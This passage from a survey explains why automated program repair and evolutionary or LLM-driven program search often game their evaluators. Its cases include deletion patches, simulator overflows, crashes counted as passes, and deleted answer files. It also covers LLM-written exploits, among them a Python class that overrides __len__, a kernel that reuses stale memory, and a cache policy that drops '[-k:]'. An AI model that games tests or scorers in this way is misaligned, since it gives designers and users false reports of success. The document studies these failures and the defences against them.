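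Qi and colleagues found that 104 of GenProg's 110 plausible patches amounted to a single deletion, however complicated they looked. Typically, one test exercised the faulty part of a feature and no other test used the feature at all, so removing the feature made the failing test pass. In libtiff, a programmer had miswritten a check for integer overflow. The patches removed the check, which reopened a security hole that would let a remote attacker run code. Another patch left the compression program gzip unable to decompress ordinary files.

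Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a system that can only remove functionality. It forces a branch to go one way, inserts an early return, or deletes a statement. It tries these edits in a fixed order, without a population or crossover, and has fewer than 1,700 candidates per defect. Kali found plausible patches for 27 defects and correct ones for 3, so it did at least as well as each of the three systems it imitated.

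To see whether better tests would help, Qi and colleagues repaired the testing code, added their new tests and reran GenProg on the defects it had patched incorrectly. It produced 13 new patches for two defects, all wrong. After they added two more tests, GenProg produced no patches.

A simple model explains this outcome. Suppose each candidate patch has probability c of being correct and probability w of passing the tests but being wrong, and the search stops at the first patch that passes. If candidates are independent, that patch is wrong with probability w/(w + c). When wrong patches that pass are nine times as common as correct ones, 90% of the runs that find a passing patch end with a wrong one, however many candidates they try. Better tests reduce w without changing c. If c is zero, the search can find only wrong patches, and better tests eliminate those.

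For most of the C defects, c seems to have been zero. Qi and colleagues cite a later system, SPR, whose possible edits included correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects. GenProg's possible edits included only 3 of those patches. The fitness function also gave the search little guidance, because most of the faulty programs failed only one test. No score between the unpatched program's and a perfect one could show that a candidate was getting closer. Qi and colleagues argue that genetic search easily turns into random search under those conditions.

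Kali also shows that evolution isn't what makes a repair system produce wrong patches. Any search that accepts whatever passes will do it.

### When a deletion is useful

Removing code is sometimes the right repair. For two of the three defects that Kali repaired correctly, the developers' own fix was also simply to delete an if statement.

A wrong deletion can still help a developer locate a bug. Qi and colleagues compared Kali's 24 wrong patches with the developers' fixes. Thirteen changed the same line as the fix, five changed the same function, and another five changed code connected to the fix in some other way. Only one appeared to provide no useful information. This is decent evidence that the patches point to the right place, though the comparison did not measure whether developers debug faster with them.

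An incorrect patch can also keep a program running. The web server lighttpd would not start if its configuration contained an unknown setting, and the patches removed that check. Programmers do something similar when they disable assertions in a released product. But if the deleted check protected against an attack, it is worse for the program to keep running than to stop.

All these benefits depend on someone reading the patch as a clue. If the repair system installs the patch automatically because it passed the tests, the program loses the feature.

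### Held-out tests on student programs

Smith and colleagues withheld some tests from the search to measure how much harm the overfitting does. They used 998 faulty versions of six small C programs, all submitted by students in an introductory course. Each program had two test suites. The instructor wrote one from the assignment's requirements, and the tool KLEE generated most of the other from a correct solution, so that the tests covered every branch of that solution.

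The repair systems were given the instructor's tests, and the second suite was held out to evaluate the patches. By definition, every patch passed all the instructor's tests. The median GenProg patch passed 75.0% of the held-out tests, and the mean was 68.7%. For RSRepair, which Smith and colleagues call TrpAutoRepair, its earlier name, the median was also 75.0% and the mean was 72.1%.

The systems produced worse patches when given only a quarter, half or three quarters of the instructor's tests. Minimising GenProg's patches made no measurable difference to overfitting. Running GenProg up to 20 times and letting the resulting programs vote on each output made no measurable difference either, because the patches were too alike. RSRepair was more likely to break behaviour than to fix it when the original program already passed most of its tests, as software that people rely on usually does.

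The students could see how many of the instructor's tests they passed but not the tests themselves, and their fixes also overfitted. Smith and colleagues found no significant difference between the students and the repair systems on the held-out tests. Students are a weak standard of comparison, but the result suggests that using a test count to guide any kind of debugging causes some of the overfitting.

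Where the tests came from mattered a great deal. When the search used the KLEE tests and the instructor's were held out, patches overfitted much more. One of the assignments shows why. It asked for the median of three numbers, and these were its KLEE tests:

| Input | 0, 0, 0 | 2, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 2, 1 | 0, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

One student's program failed only the second test, because it returned nothing when the third number was the median and the first was the largest. GenProg produced two quite different patches for this program, both with perfect scores. One made the program return the third number whenever the earlier conditions had failed. The other made it return the third number in most cases where the second was smaller than the first, so for 6, 2, 8 it returned 8 instead of 6. The second patch passed five of the instructor's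 seven tests, one fewer than the original program.

Both patches keep the student's checks for equal numbers. These checks are correct, because if two of three numbers are equal, that number is the median, but Smith and colleagues call them incorrect and criticise both patches for keeping them. The first patch therefore works for every input. The score could not distinguish this complete repair from the second patch, which did damage, and GenProg's random seed determined which of the two it produced.

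Generating more tests automatically only partly solves the problem. Each new test needs an expected output, and during a repair the obvious source is the faulty program. Such tests can catch a patch that breaks something that used to work, but they do little to catch an incomplete fix, because the faulty program can't supply the right answer in the cases it gets wrong.

### Real bugs in Java

Student programs are tiny, and the C programs had faulty testing code, so either result might have been specific to the programs tested. In *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs in Java*, Martinez, Xuan and colleagues (2018) tested three repair systems on 224 bugs from Defects4J, a collection of real bugs from open-source Java projects with modern test suites. Two of the systems, jGenProg and jKali, were Java versions of GenProg and Kali. The third, Nopol, uses a logic solver instead of evolution to work out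 a new if-condition.

The three systems found plausible patches for 47 of the bugs. Martinez and colleagues spent more than ten full days judging the 84 patches by hand and concluded that 9 of the 47 bugs had a correct patch.

| System | Plausible patches | Correct | Incorrect | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| jGenProg | 27 | 5 | 18 | 4 |
| jKali | 22 | 1 | 18 | 3 |
| Nopol | 35 | 5 | 25 | 5 |

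Some wrong patches removed untested behaviour, as in C. Others fitted the test data too closely. For example, if the failing test used a 2 × 2 matrix, the patch might make the code work only for matrices of that size.

Evolutionary search did better here than in the C study. Four of jGenProg's five correct patches were for bugs that neither of the other systems repaired correctly. One of these bugs was a method call missing an argument, which jGenProg restored exactly as the developer had. The fifth patch only deleted code, which was the right fix, and jKali found it too. jGenProg might have found more correct patches, since Martinez and colleagues ran it only once on nearly every bug.

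### Why the estimated rates differ

Ye, Martinez and Monperrus (2019), in *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale*, cite an overfitting rate of 92–98% from Qi and colleagues and one of 73–81% from another study. Much of the gap may come from what each percentage counts. The data from Qi and colleagues yield several different rates:

| Measure | GenProg | RSRepair | AE |
|---|---|---|---|
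| Defects attempted that got no correct patch | 98% | 92% | 97% |
| Plausible patches that were wrong | 95% | 91% | 89% |
| Defects with a plausible patch but no correct one | 89% | 80% | 89% |

The range of 92–98% matches the top row. That row includes defects for which the system found no plausible patch, which is a failure to repair rather than overfitting. The middle row is a better measure of how far to trust a patch that has passed the tests.

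The 73–81% range also comes from different programs and a different method. Lo, Le Goues and their co-authors studied repair systems that derive constraints from a program's behaviour and solve them, without evolutionary search. They evaluated these systems on Codeflaws and the student programs that Smith and colleagues had used. The lower rate could reflect the method, the small programs or the quality of the tests, and it's impossible to tell which from the two ranges alone.

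The reported share of incorrect patches also depends on how researchers judge correctness. In the Java study, 73% of patches were incorrect, or 85% excluding undecided ones. Held-out tests tend to underestimate the problem because they too miss some incorrect patches. Ye and colleagues generated millions of tests from the developers' fixes, and these caught 274 of 381 patches (72%) that earlier researchers had judged to be overfitting.

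Human judges also disagree. Ye and colleagues describe one patch that three repair systems had produced. The first team called it correct, the second called it overfitting, and the jGenProg team left it undecided. Independent reviewers called it overfitting. After discussing it by email, the second team and the jGenProg team agreed that it was correct. Requiring a patch to look like the developer's would be too strict. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2019), in *How Different Is It Between Machine-Generated and Developer-Provided Patches?*, assembled 177 machine-made patches that had survived a second check and found that 25.4% were written differently from the developer's fix. Their collection kept only 9 of the 11 patches that Martinez and colleagues had counted as correct.

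By each of these counts, most of the older systems' patches that passed the tests were wrong, so passing the tests is still not a good measure of success.

### Programs written from scratch

Genetic programming can also write a whole program from examples of inputs and outputs, a task called program synthesis. Without human-written code to determine most of the behaviour, the examples have to specify more of it. The six KLEE tests for the median would be a poor guide, because this program passes all of them: if the second number is smaller than the first, return the third; otherwise return the smaller of the second and third. It never returns the first number and fails three of the instructor's seven tests.

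Researchers in program synthesis therefore usually report success on unseen cases. Thomas Helmuth and Lee Spector's *General Program Synthesis Benchmark Suite* (2015) contains 29 introductory programming problems, including the median, each with training cases for the search and separate cases for checking the result. In later work with Nicholas McPhee and Edward Pantridge, they found that smaller evolved programs tended to generalise better. Removing parts of a finished program that did not affect its errors on the training cases significantly improved its results on unseen ones.

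This seems to conflict with the finding that minimising GenProg's patches didn't help. A likely reason for the difference is that a program evolved from scratch carries a lot of surplus code, which can do anything on a new input. A GenProg patch is a few edits to a human-written program, and the harmful edit is often the one that makes the failing test pass.

### Patches from language models

Language models now write many automated repairs, usually without breeding patches from a scored population as evolutionary search does. A typical system reads a bug report, explores the code, edits it and runs some tests. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025), by You Wang, Michael Pradel and Zhongxin Liu, examined such systems on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects. A patch counts as a solution if it passes the benchmark's tests. Nearly 30%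 of the patches that passed behaved differently from the developers' fixes. On manual inspection, more than a quarter of those were certainly wrong, which would be about 8% of all the patches that passed.

That is far below the rates for GenProg, though the programs, tests and standards of proof all differ. A language model can write statements that appear nowhere in the program, and it can use the bug report as well as the tests. Both should raise c, the chance that a candidate is correct, and so lower the share of wrong patches among those that pass. Neither makes the tests more complete, so a wrong patch still passes if the tests don't check for its error.

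## Programs that exploit faults in simulators and test software

Adding tests doesn't help when the software that runs them reports the wrong result. A simulator may contain an arithmetic error, or a test script may record a crash as a pass. Researchers found evolved programs that exploited such faults many times before evolutionary searches used language models to write program variants.

### The aircraft-braking controllers

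In 1997 Robert Feldt used genetic programming to evolve the controller of a system that stops landing aircraft (Feldt 1998, *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming*). The aircraft hooks a cable held back by two drums. Every 10 metres, the controller reads how much cable has run out and how fast the drums are turning, then sets the pressure on their brakes. A simulator calculates the motion and forces for aircraft of 4 to 25 tonnes landing at 30 to 100 metres per second. The evaluator adds penalties if the aircraft runs past 335 metres, or if the force on the cable, the pilot or the aircraft's hook exceeds a limit.

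Feldt expected the search to take many generations, but according to Lehman and colleagues, it produced nearly perfect controllers almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. These controllers exploited a fault in the simulator's force calculation. They created a force too large for the computer to store, so the number rolled over to zero, and the evaluator recorded some of the most violent landings as the gentlest.

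The scoring relied on more force always giving a larger number. A basic physics calculation could have exposed the error. Stopping the most energetic aircraft in Feldt's specification within 335 metres takes an average force of about 263 kilonewtons, so a successful stop with hardly any force is impossible.

Lehman and colleagues don't describe the fix, but Feldt's published results suggest that the fault no longer helped the programs. The best of 80 evolved controllers failed 392 of 10,000 test landings, and the average one failed about 1,300. Feldt calls the evaluation environment "a single point of failure", because the search uses it to evaluate every program.

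### Errors that ordinary motion hides

Some simulators are accurate only for the movements their developers had in mind. In the 1990s Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures to swim in a simulator that used Euler's method, which treats speed and acceleration as constant over each short time step. Some creatures twitched small body parts so quickly that this approximation failed, and they swam at impossible speeds.

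The extra energy comes from numerical error, as a simulated weight on a frictionless spring shows. The weight's energy should stay constant, but Euler's method multiplies it by 1 + (ωΔt)² at each step, where ω measures how fast the weight oscillates and Δt is the length of the step. Over 1,000 steps, the energy grows by about 10% if ωΔt is 0.01, but about 21,000-fold if the weight oscillates ten times as fast. A developer who watched only slow movements would hardly notice the error. After the simulator was patched, Sims's creatures evolved realistic ways of moving.

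Nick Cheney and his colleagues evolved soft robots made of small cells. To save computing time, their simulator took longer time steps for robots with fewer cells, on the assumption that small robots were stable enough to simulate coarsely. The search produced robots with only a few cells. During one long step, their lowest cells sank into the ground before the simulator detected a collision, and the corrective force then pushed them up again. This made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the floor. To prevent this, Cheney's team raised the minimum body size, increased the damping on contact with the ground and changed how the simulator chose the time step.

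### Test scripts that misread the result

Westley Weimer (2013), one of GenProg's developers, lists such failures in the keynote *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*. One was a patch for the PHP interpreter that made it crash every time and still pass its tests. When a program ends, the operating system returns a number that combines its exit code and the reason for any crash. PHP's test software and GenProg's unpacked this number differently, so a crash counted as a pass. On Unix, for example, code that reads only the part holding the exit code can get 0, the code for success, from a program that crashed.

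In another project, the evaluator limited processor time to stop infinite loops. GenProg produced programs that slept forever, using so little processor time that they never reached the limit. A limit on elapsed time would have stopped them too, because it applies whether or not a program keeps the processor busy. Staying under the limit does not by itself pass a test, but Weimer warns about tests that pass whenever a particular bad string is absent from the output, and a program that never prints anything would pass such a test.

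### The tic-tac-toe player

The evaluator can also include other programs, such as opponents in a game. In 1997 students in Risto Miikkulainen's AI class at the University of Texas at Austin entered programs in a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. One entry was an evolved neural network. Evolution favoured networks that opened with a move extremely far from the centre, and these won many games. The opponents stored the board as a grid and enlarged it to include the new move, so they ran out of memory, crashed and forfeited.

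The network could reach such distant squares because its output passed through an exponential function. If the coordinate is eˣ, where x is the output, then an output of 7 gives a square about 1,100 places away, and an output of 14 gives one about 1.2 million places away. A grid a million squares on each side has a trillion squares, so storing it at one byte per square takes a terabyte of memory. An opponent that stored only the occupied squares would have needed just one more entry to record the distant move.

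The score counted wins, on the assumption that the better player wins. But wins also depended on how each opponent managed memory, which presumably nobody had meant to test.

### When one program changes every score

GenProg's evaluator compared each program's output with the correct output, stored in text files, and gave higher scores for smaller differences. After several generations, many programs suddenly received perfect scores, but when the researchers inspected them, they were still broken. One program had deleted the answer files when it ran, and with the files missing, the evaluator gave perfect scores to that program and all its peers.

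Suppose five programs run in the order below, and the third one deletes the files.

| Program | Score with the files in place | Score it receives |
|---|---|---|
| First | 70 | 70 |
| Second | 40 | 40 |
| Third (deletes the files) | 20 | 100 |
| Fourth | 90 | 100 |
| Fifth | 10 | 100 |

If the search keeps the top three, it discards the second-best program and keeps the worst. In the next generation every program scores 100, whatever it does. Selection is then random, so the covariance between true quality and number of offspring is zero on average.

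An overflow in the braking simulator helps only the controller that causes it, so the exploit has to spread by inheritance. It can still spread quickly, with one program's descendants making up about 96% of a population of 1,000 after five generations if tournaments have five entrants, programs with the exploit always win, and children inherit it intact. All of these descendants contain the code responsible, so a designer can find it by examining any of them.

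By contrast, the program that deleted the files has no advantage over the others once they all score 100. Its lineage can die out through genetic drift while the files stay missing, and a designer who then searches the population for code that deletes files will find none. Removing the program does not correct the scores, so the designer has to restore the files and rescore every program that ran after the deletion.

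Restoring the files before each run would protect the other programs, but it would also give the deleting program an advantage, so selection would spread it. The evaluator also has to treat a missing file as an error or prevent programs from deleting files.

Programs can also disrupt the whole search without improving their scores. Weimer lists candidates that shut down the command shell that started them, and others that used so much memory that Linux began killing random processes, including GenProg. Some emailed the developers so often that Amazon, which provided the servers, sent a spam warning.

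### A circuit that worked on one chip

Testing evolved designs on real hardware instead of in a simulator removes errors in simulated physics but leaves open the question of what a measurement represents. In the best-known case, reported in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1997), Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose internal connections can be set by software. He scored each circuit by measuring it as it ran on a real chip.

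The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. The trade article *Evolvable hardware* notes that the circuit occupied a corner of the chip and had no clock. A clock synchronizes the parts of a circuit, so small differences in their speed don't matter. McDaniel, in slides on the experiment, gives a population of 50 circuits, each encoded as 1,800 bits, with an average of 2.7 mutated bits per circuit. The 1,800 bits configured a block of 10 by 10 cells.

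Lehman and colleagues report that after 5,000 generations, one circuit distinguished the tones perfectly. But it worked only at laboratory temperatures and depended on manufacturing peculiarities of that particular chip. When Thompson disabled cells that had no connection to the main circuit, expecting no effect, performance got worse. Lehman and colleagues attribute this to subtle electromagnetic coupling between the cells.

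The measurements were correct, because the circuit did distinguish the tones on that chip. But success on one chip in one room did not carry over to others as assumed, so this is closer to overfitting than to a software bug. Lehman and colleagues count it among the valid but unexpected solutions. To find a design that can be copied onto other chips, an experimenter could score each circuit on several chips at different temperatures, though this would require more measurements.

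### Why the search finds these faults

An evolutionary search runs the evaluator on far more and much stranger behaviour than a person would. With Feldt's published settings of 1,000 programs, 200 generations and 25 test landings per program, a single run simulates about five million landings. A randomly assembled formula can, as easily as it produces sensible brake pressures, produce absurd ones that an engineer testing the simulator probably wouldn't choose.

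An evolutionary search can exploit a fault if just one candidate triggers it and receives a better score, even if the search has no representation of the fault or information about its cause. An evolutionary algorithm playing the Atari game Q*bert found a sequence of moves that completed the first level without advancing to the next, and the game then kept awarding points. The record score rose from about 24,000 to nearly a million. The game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, did not know of the bug, although people had played the game for decades.

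An exploit is also often easier to find than a real solution. Many random edits make a program crash, so GenProg did not have to search long for a program that always crashed. If any particular edit turns up in one candidate in 1,000, an exploit that needs one edit appears after about 1,000 candidates. A repair that needs two particular edits, with no reward for either one alone, appears after about a million. This difference shrinks if the fitness function rewards progress towards the repair.

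Evolutionary search also favours solutions that are easy to find when they don't exploit a fault. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved robots to drive towards a light, and many of them got there by spinning. Spinning solutions made up an extremely large part of the search space, whereas the textbook method needs a delicate balance between the two wheels. Spinning was also more robust.

### What the collection can show

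Much of this evidence comes from Lehman and colleagues, who asked for stories on the field's mailing lists and received over 90. The first version of their paper included 27 of them, and a later version included 32. The first-hand accounts cover subjects including program repair, aircraft braking, simulated animals and video games, which is good evidence that the effect does not depend on one kind of program or one careless laboratory.

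"The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution" does not show how often evolved programs exploit faults in simulators and test software. People submitted stories because they were surprising, and the organisers chose what they called the "greatest hits". Nobody counted the runs in which nothing odd happened. Many of the stories are about other things, such as unexpectedly good solutions or similarities to biology. The collection lists only six entries under bugs in software or hardware, although the GenProg entry about deleted files, which it lists under misspecified fitness functions, arguably belongs there too.

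Lehman and colleagues say that a mismatch between what experimenters meant to select and what they actually selected is probably the most common surprise in the field. This is an informed judgement, and they suggest a survey to measure how often researchers are surprised. They also point out that papers usually report the final, successful experiment and leave out the failed attempts before it, so the published literature probably understates the problem.

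Weimer described the deleted files and the sleeping programs five years before the collection of stories appeared, but he is also one of its co-authors, so the two sources are not independent. The searches could still be useful despite these failures. Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair*, look back on GenProg as proof that software could generate useful patches for non-trivial bugs.

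### Evolution as a software tester

Developers can use the same effect deliberately to find faults. The search then evolves test inputs instead of programs, and an input scores well if it makes the software misbehave. By 1993 researchers had used a genetic algorithm this way to search for combinations of simulated faults that would disrupt the controller of an autonomous vehicle.

Feldt (1999), in *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases*, tested 400 evolved aircraft-braking controllers on the same 10,000 landings to learn about the problem before anyone wrote the real software. Many controllers failed near the particular masses and speeds for which the specification set a limit on hook force, so Feldt suggested asking the client whether the limit should instead vary smoothly with mass and speed. No controller exceeded the limit on cable force, so a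 cheaper cable might be enough. Some controllers braked light aircraft more gently but were worse at stopping heavy ones in time, and others did the reverse, which suggested that two requirements conflicted.

*Biomimetic Software Engineering Techniques for Dependability* (Feldt, 2002) presents a workbench that searches for tests, guided by the developer's reactions. In a case study, the workbench found tests that exposed faults in both a program and its specification.

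However, the failures of evolved programs are an imperfect guide to the problem itself. Feldt's controllers could not store information between checkpoints, and he acknowledges that the hard landings might have been different if the controllers had been able to do so. A search for test inputs also has its own evaluator. If that evaluator counts a crash in the test script as a software failure, the search will favour inputs that crash the script.

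Designers can find the most basic faults without running a search. Weimer suggests asking whether an empty program, an infinite loop, or a program that always crashes could pass any of the tests.

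## Evaluator exploits when a language model writes the variants

GenProg could only delete statements or copy them from elsewhere in the same program, so its exploits were mostly crude ones in which the program crashed, slept or lost a feature. A language model can write code that appears nowhere in the parent programs. Its edits usually run, and it can make coordinated changes in several places at once. It also has broad knowledge of how programs and tests work. These abilities help it find real improvements, but they also make more complicated exploits possible.

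### Complicated exploits in a single edit

Random mutation may need about a million candidates to find an exploit that takes two edits at once. A language model can make both edits in one reply. If one reply in 1,000 contains both, the exploit appears after about 1,000 candidates.

The AlphaEvolve user study, *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, contains an example. It followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 experiments on problems of their own over three months. One of them reported that the system had defined a new type of list and changed what "length" meant for it. AlphaEvolve can't edit the evaluator, but in Python it doesn't need to, because `len` calls a method that belongs to the object it measures. An exploit of this kind might look like this:

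```
class Points(list):
    def __len__(self):
        return 1000

def solve():
    return Points([(0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0)])
```

If the evaluator loops over the points to check them against the rules, it checks only the three real points, and they pass. If it then calls `len` to count them, it gets 1,000. Copying the points into an ordinary list before counting them would prevent this version of the exploit.

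Random mutation would have to produce the class, the right method name and a large return value together, since none of them helps alone. A language model can easily write all three at once because the code is ordinary Python.

Mathematicians in the study found such exploits hard to foresee. The study calls them a frequent failure, and a particularly ingenious one because a language model writes the changes. The evidence for that judgement comes from interviews, chat messages and logs. The study did not count the exploits or compare the model with random mutation.

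AlphaEvolve's designers tried to catch exploits before a run began. They prompted a language model, the "critique agent", with known exploit patterns and had it inspect the problem description, starting program and evaluator. Users could also run the starting program in a sandbox and look at its scores and pictures of its output. Participants in the study found the critique helpful, but exploits still commonly appeared once evolution started. Many therefore began with short runs, watched for cheating, fixed the evaluator and restarted before committing to a run of several days. The study acknowledges that evidence that its tools work is limited.

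### How an exploit spreads through prompts

In classical genetic programming, an exploit usually spreads from parent to child. LLM-driven search adds another route, because the prompt contains other programs besides the parent. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenEvolve's prompt includes the whole parent program and three to five others from the archive, chosen for high scores or for being different. If one of these contains an exploit, the model can copy it into a program from an unrelated lineage.

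If each prompt shows four programs drawn at random from the ten with the highest scores, and one of the ten contains an exploit, 40% of prompts will show it. With two such programs, 67% will, and with three, 83%. Each copy that reaches the top ten makes further copying more likely. Deleting the original program and all its descendants may not remove the exploit, because other lineages may already have it.

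A diverse archive offers only partial protection. OpenEvolve uses MAP-Elites to keep programs that differ in length and code, but such programs can still contain the same exploit. Separate islands slow an exploit's spread, but the system regularly copies programs between them.

AlphaEvolve's "search mode" could spread the results of an exploit as well as its code. In this mode, described in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, each program receives the best mathematical object found so far and has a fixed time to improve it. If the evaluator wrongly gives an invalid object a high score, later programs will start from that object, even those that contain no exploit.

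### The audit of 600 runs

Oved and colleagues checked how often the best program of a run was an exploit. They analysed three search strategies, OpenEvolve, EvoX (which also evolves its rule for choosing parents) and AdaEvolve (which adapts its search during a run). Each strategy had 40 runs of 200 iterations on each of five tasks, for a total of 600 runs and about 120,000 candidate programs, all written by OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. For comparison, they drew 8,000 independent programs per task.

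They re-ran programs for two of the tasks to measure directly whether a program had done all the work, because the logs did not show this. Within each run, they went through the candidates in order and re-ran one only if its score would beat the best program that had already passed the check. They therefore re-ran about six programs per run instead of 200. They applied the same check to the independent programs.

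The largest error was in transaction scheduling, where the program orders database transactions to avoid conflicts and finish the whole batch quickly. AdaEvolve's winning program placed only 3 of the 300 transactions. It scored 21,277, while the best valid schedules scored about 4,400.

*Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) says that maximising throughput in this task is equivalent to minimising the total time, which is true only while the number of transactions is fixed. If the score is inversely proportional to total time, the exploit finished 4.8 times sooner than a good schedule but did 1% of the work, so its real throughput was about a twentieth of the good schedule's.

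Before the audit, AdaEvolve's best score was 5.06 times that of independent sampling with the same number of tokens. After the audit, the ratio was 1.02. OpenEvolve's ratio fell from 1.14 to 1.02, and EvoX's stayed at 1.04 because all 40 of its winners had placed every transaction. The exploit had therefore made AdaEvolve look far better than OpenEvolve and EvoX, when all three were about equally good.

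In the worst run, all 69 top-ranked programs shared this exploit, and more than a third of all candidates had the score it produced. A designer who rejected the winner would have found the same exploit in each of the next 68 programs.

The audit covered all five tasks:

| Task | What the scorer accepted | Runs won by such a program | Effect on the ratio of evolution to sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
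| Transaction scheduling | 3 of 300 transactions placed | 3 of 120 | Fell from 5.06 to 1.02 |
| Cloudcast (copying data between clouds) | No data sent | 2 of 113 | Less than 0.1% |
| Cloudcast | A false price | 2 of 113 | Fell from 1.08 to 1.05 |
| PRISM (serving language models) | 2% of requests served | 22 of 120 | None, because the analysis had already excluded them |
| Circle packing | No faulty programs | 0 of 120 | None |
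| Heilbronn triangles | No faulty programs | 0 of 120 | None |

The false prices were the hardest to detect. Cloudcast's simulator calculates the cost of a plan from route data that the program submits, so a program can lower the calculated cost by submitting cheaper routes than the network offers. The plan still delivers all the data, so it passes a check for missing data, and rerunning the program produces the same false price. Oved and colleagues found these programs only by comparing the submitted routes with the real network.

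Circle packing and the Heilbronn problem served as controls because their evaluators check the output directly. The Heilbronn evaluator, for example, rejects any answer that places a point outside the triangle.

Three of the 120 runs produced bad winners, and the risk is higher for a designer who does many runs and keeps only the best result. If every run has the same 2.5% chance of ending in an exploit that outscores all valid programs, the best of 40 runs is an exploit 64% of the time. This is the same calculation as for rare exploits, with whole runs in place of candidates.

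Oved and colleagues repeated the three systems tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash. All 118 transaction-scheduling winners they checked placed every transaction, but three Cloudcast winners misreported their price. The scheduling result doesn't establish that Gemini is less prone to the scheduling exploit. If the three runs with that exploit were scattered at random among all 238 runs, all three would fall in the GPT-5 mini group about 13% of the time.

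The audited benefit of evolution was also much larger with Gemini. Across the nine combinations of systems task and strategy, evolution beat independent sampling by an average of 30% with Gemini and about 2% with GPT-5 mini. So removing exploits does not always remove most of evolution's advantage.

### Scores that measure half of the aim

Many of these exploits arise when the designer wants a job done cheaply, quickly or evenly, but the score measures only cost, speed or evenness and doesn't check whether the program does the job.

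Cheng and colleagues encountered this when they evolved a load balancer for mixture-of-experts models, which are language models with many subnetworks called experts. Some experts get much more work than others, so the balancer copies the busy ones and spreads the copies over the available GPUs. The score combined the balancer's speed with its balance, defined as the average load per GPU divided by the highest load. If four GPUs have loads of 10, 20, 30 and 40, the balance is 25/40, or 0.63. If a program discards enough work to leave each GPU with a load of 10, the balance rises to 1, the highest possible value.

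One evolved program achieved a high balance by giving zero weight to 97% of the experts. Cheng and colleagues fixed this by requiring at least one copy of every expert.

Cheng and colleagues found similar exploits in three other tasks. In Cloudcast, a program left out part of the data and cut costs by 90%. In PRISM, a program deleted the variable that held the GPU memory limit, then caught and ignored the resulting error, so the limit no longer applied. In a task about teams of AI agents, some programs skipped a stage of the evaluation. They saw more exploits, and subtler ones, when the model could rewrite whole files instead of making limited edits.

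The Cloudcast exploit was described in 2025, but the scorer that Oved and colleagues used in 2026 still accepted plans that sent no data. Publishing an exploit doesn't protect later users of a benchmark unless someone also fixes the scorer.

### A cache policy that threw nothing away

A language model stores intermediate results for every token of its input in a key-value cache, which takes up a lot of memory. Poudel and colleagues used OpenEvolve to find a rule for discarding most of this cache without making the model much less accurate on RULER, a set of tests that includes finding facts in long texts. The score in their experiments measured the model's accuracy but not how much of the cache the rule discarded.

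Two of four runs produced policies that scored 95.6 while supposedly discarding 88% of the cache. The model scored 95.7 with its full cache, which made the results suspicious. On inspection, the policies had discarded nothing. The original program chose which tokens to keep with this line:

```
return np.argpartition(scores, -k)[-k:]
```

`argpartition` lists the positions of all tokens, with the k highest-scoring ones at the end, and `[-k:]` keeps only those k. The language model had dropped `[-k:]`, so the policy returned every position. The evaluator measured accuracy but did not count the tokens.

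This exploit deletes only five characters, and random mutation could also have found it. It was almost unbeatable, because discarding information rarely makes a model more accurate. When Poudel and colleagues restored the missing characters, the two policies scored 68.2 and 27.0, compared with 70.6 for an existing method designed by people.

In a longer run, the same exploit displaced a program that worked. At iteration 1,073, the best program scored 90.7 and actually compressed the cache. By iteration 1,264, a program from another lineage had replaced it, scoring 95.6 by again dropping `[-k:]`. This is a clear case of goal drift, because the best program no longer did what the designers wanted even though the fitness function had not changed.

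In the longer run, the deleted characters were outside the section that comments marked as editable. Poudel and colleagues had assumed that OpenEvolve would enforce those markers, but it accepted edits anywhere in the file. Its standard prompt did not mention the markers, so the model was not told to leave the selection code alone. The evaluator now checks how many tokens a policy keeps and treats a wrong number as invalid output.

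### GPU programs that avoided the correctness check

In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which combined a language model with evolutionary search to write fast kernels, the programs that run on a GPU. The company claimed that its kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than ordinary code in PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports that outside analysts could not confirm the speed-ups.

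Sakana then published a correction, which Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer* (2025) reproduces. The company said its system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code and used it in a number of cases to avoid the correctness check. It credited the discovery of the problem to an outside reader who had tested the kernels.

Memory handling can defeat such a check in several ways. For example, if the evaluator calculates the correct answer first and then releases the memory that held it, a kernel that calculates nothing may receive the same memory and return the old answer. The output is then correct, and the kernel appears extremely fast.

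The problem also affected KernelBench, an existing benchmark. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025) gives examples of kernels that pass its checks and achieve fake speed-ups of 50 to 120 times. The paper introduces a stricter benchmark, robust-kbench, which tests the calculations used to train a neural network as well as those used to run it.

Sakana's public archive contains about 30,000 kernels, and later researchers have had to filter it. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) compared its results with the archive on 59 problems. For each problem, reviewers started with the fastest kernel the archive listed as correct. If that kernel gamed the test or relied only on PyTorch, they rejected it and went on to the next fastest.

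### Numerical checks in mathematics

Mathematical problems usually have precise rules, but an evaluator may check them only approximately. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems. They report a "cheating phenomenon" in which the system exploited flaws in the evaluation instead of finding real solutions. One cause was a "leaky verifier" that checked a condition such as positivity only at separate points, although it had to hold everywhere. Another was unreliable answers from cheap language models used in the evaluation.

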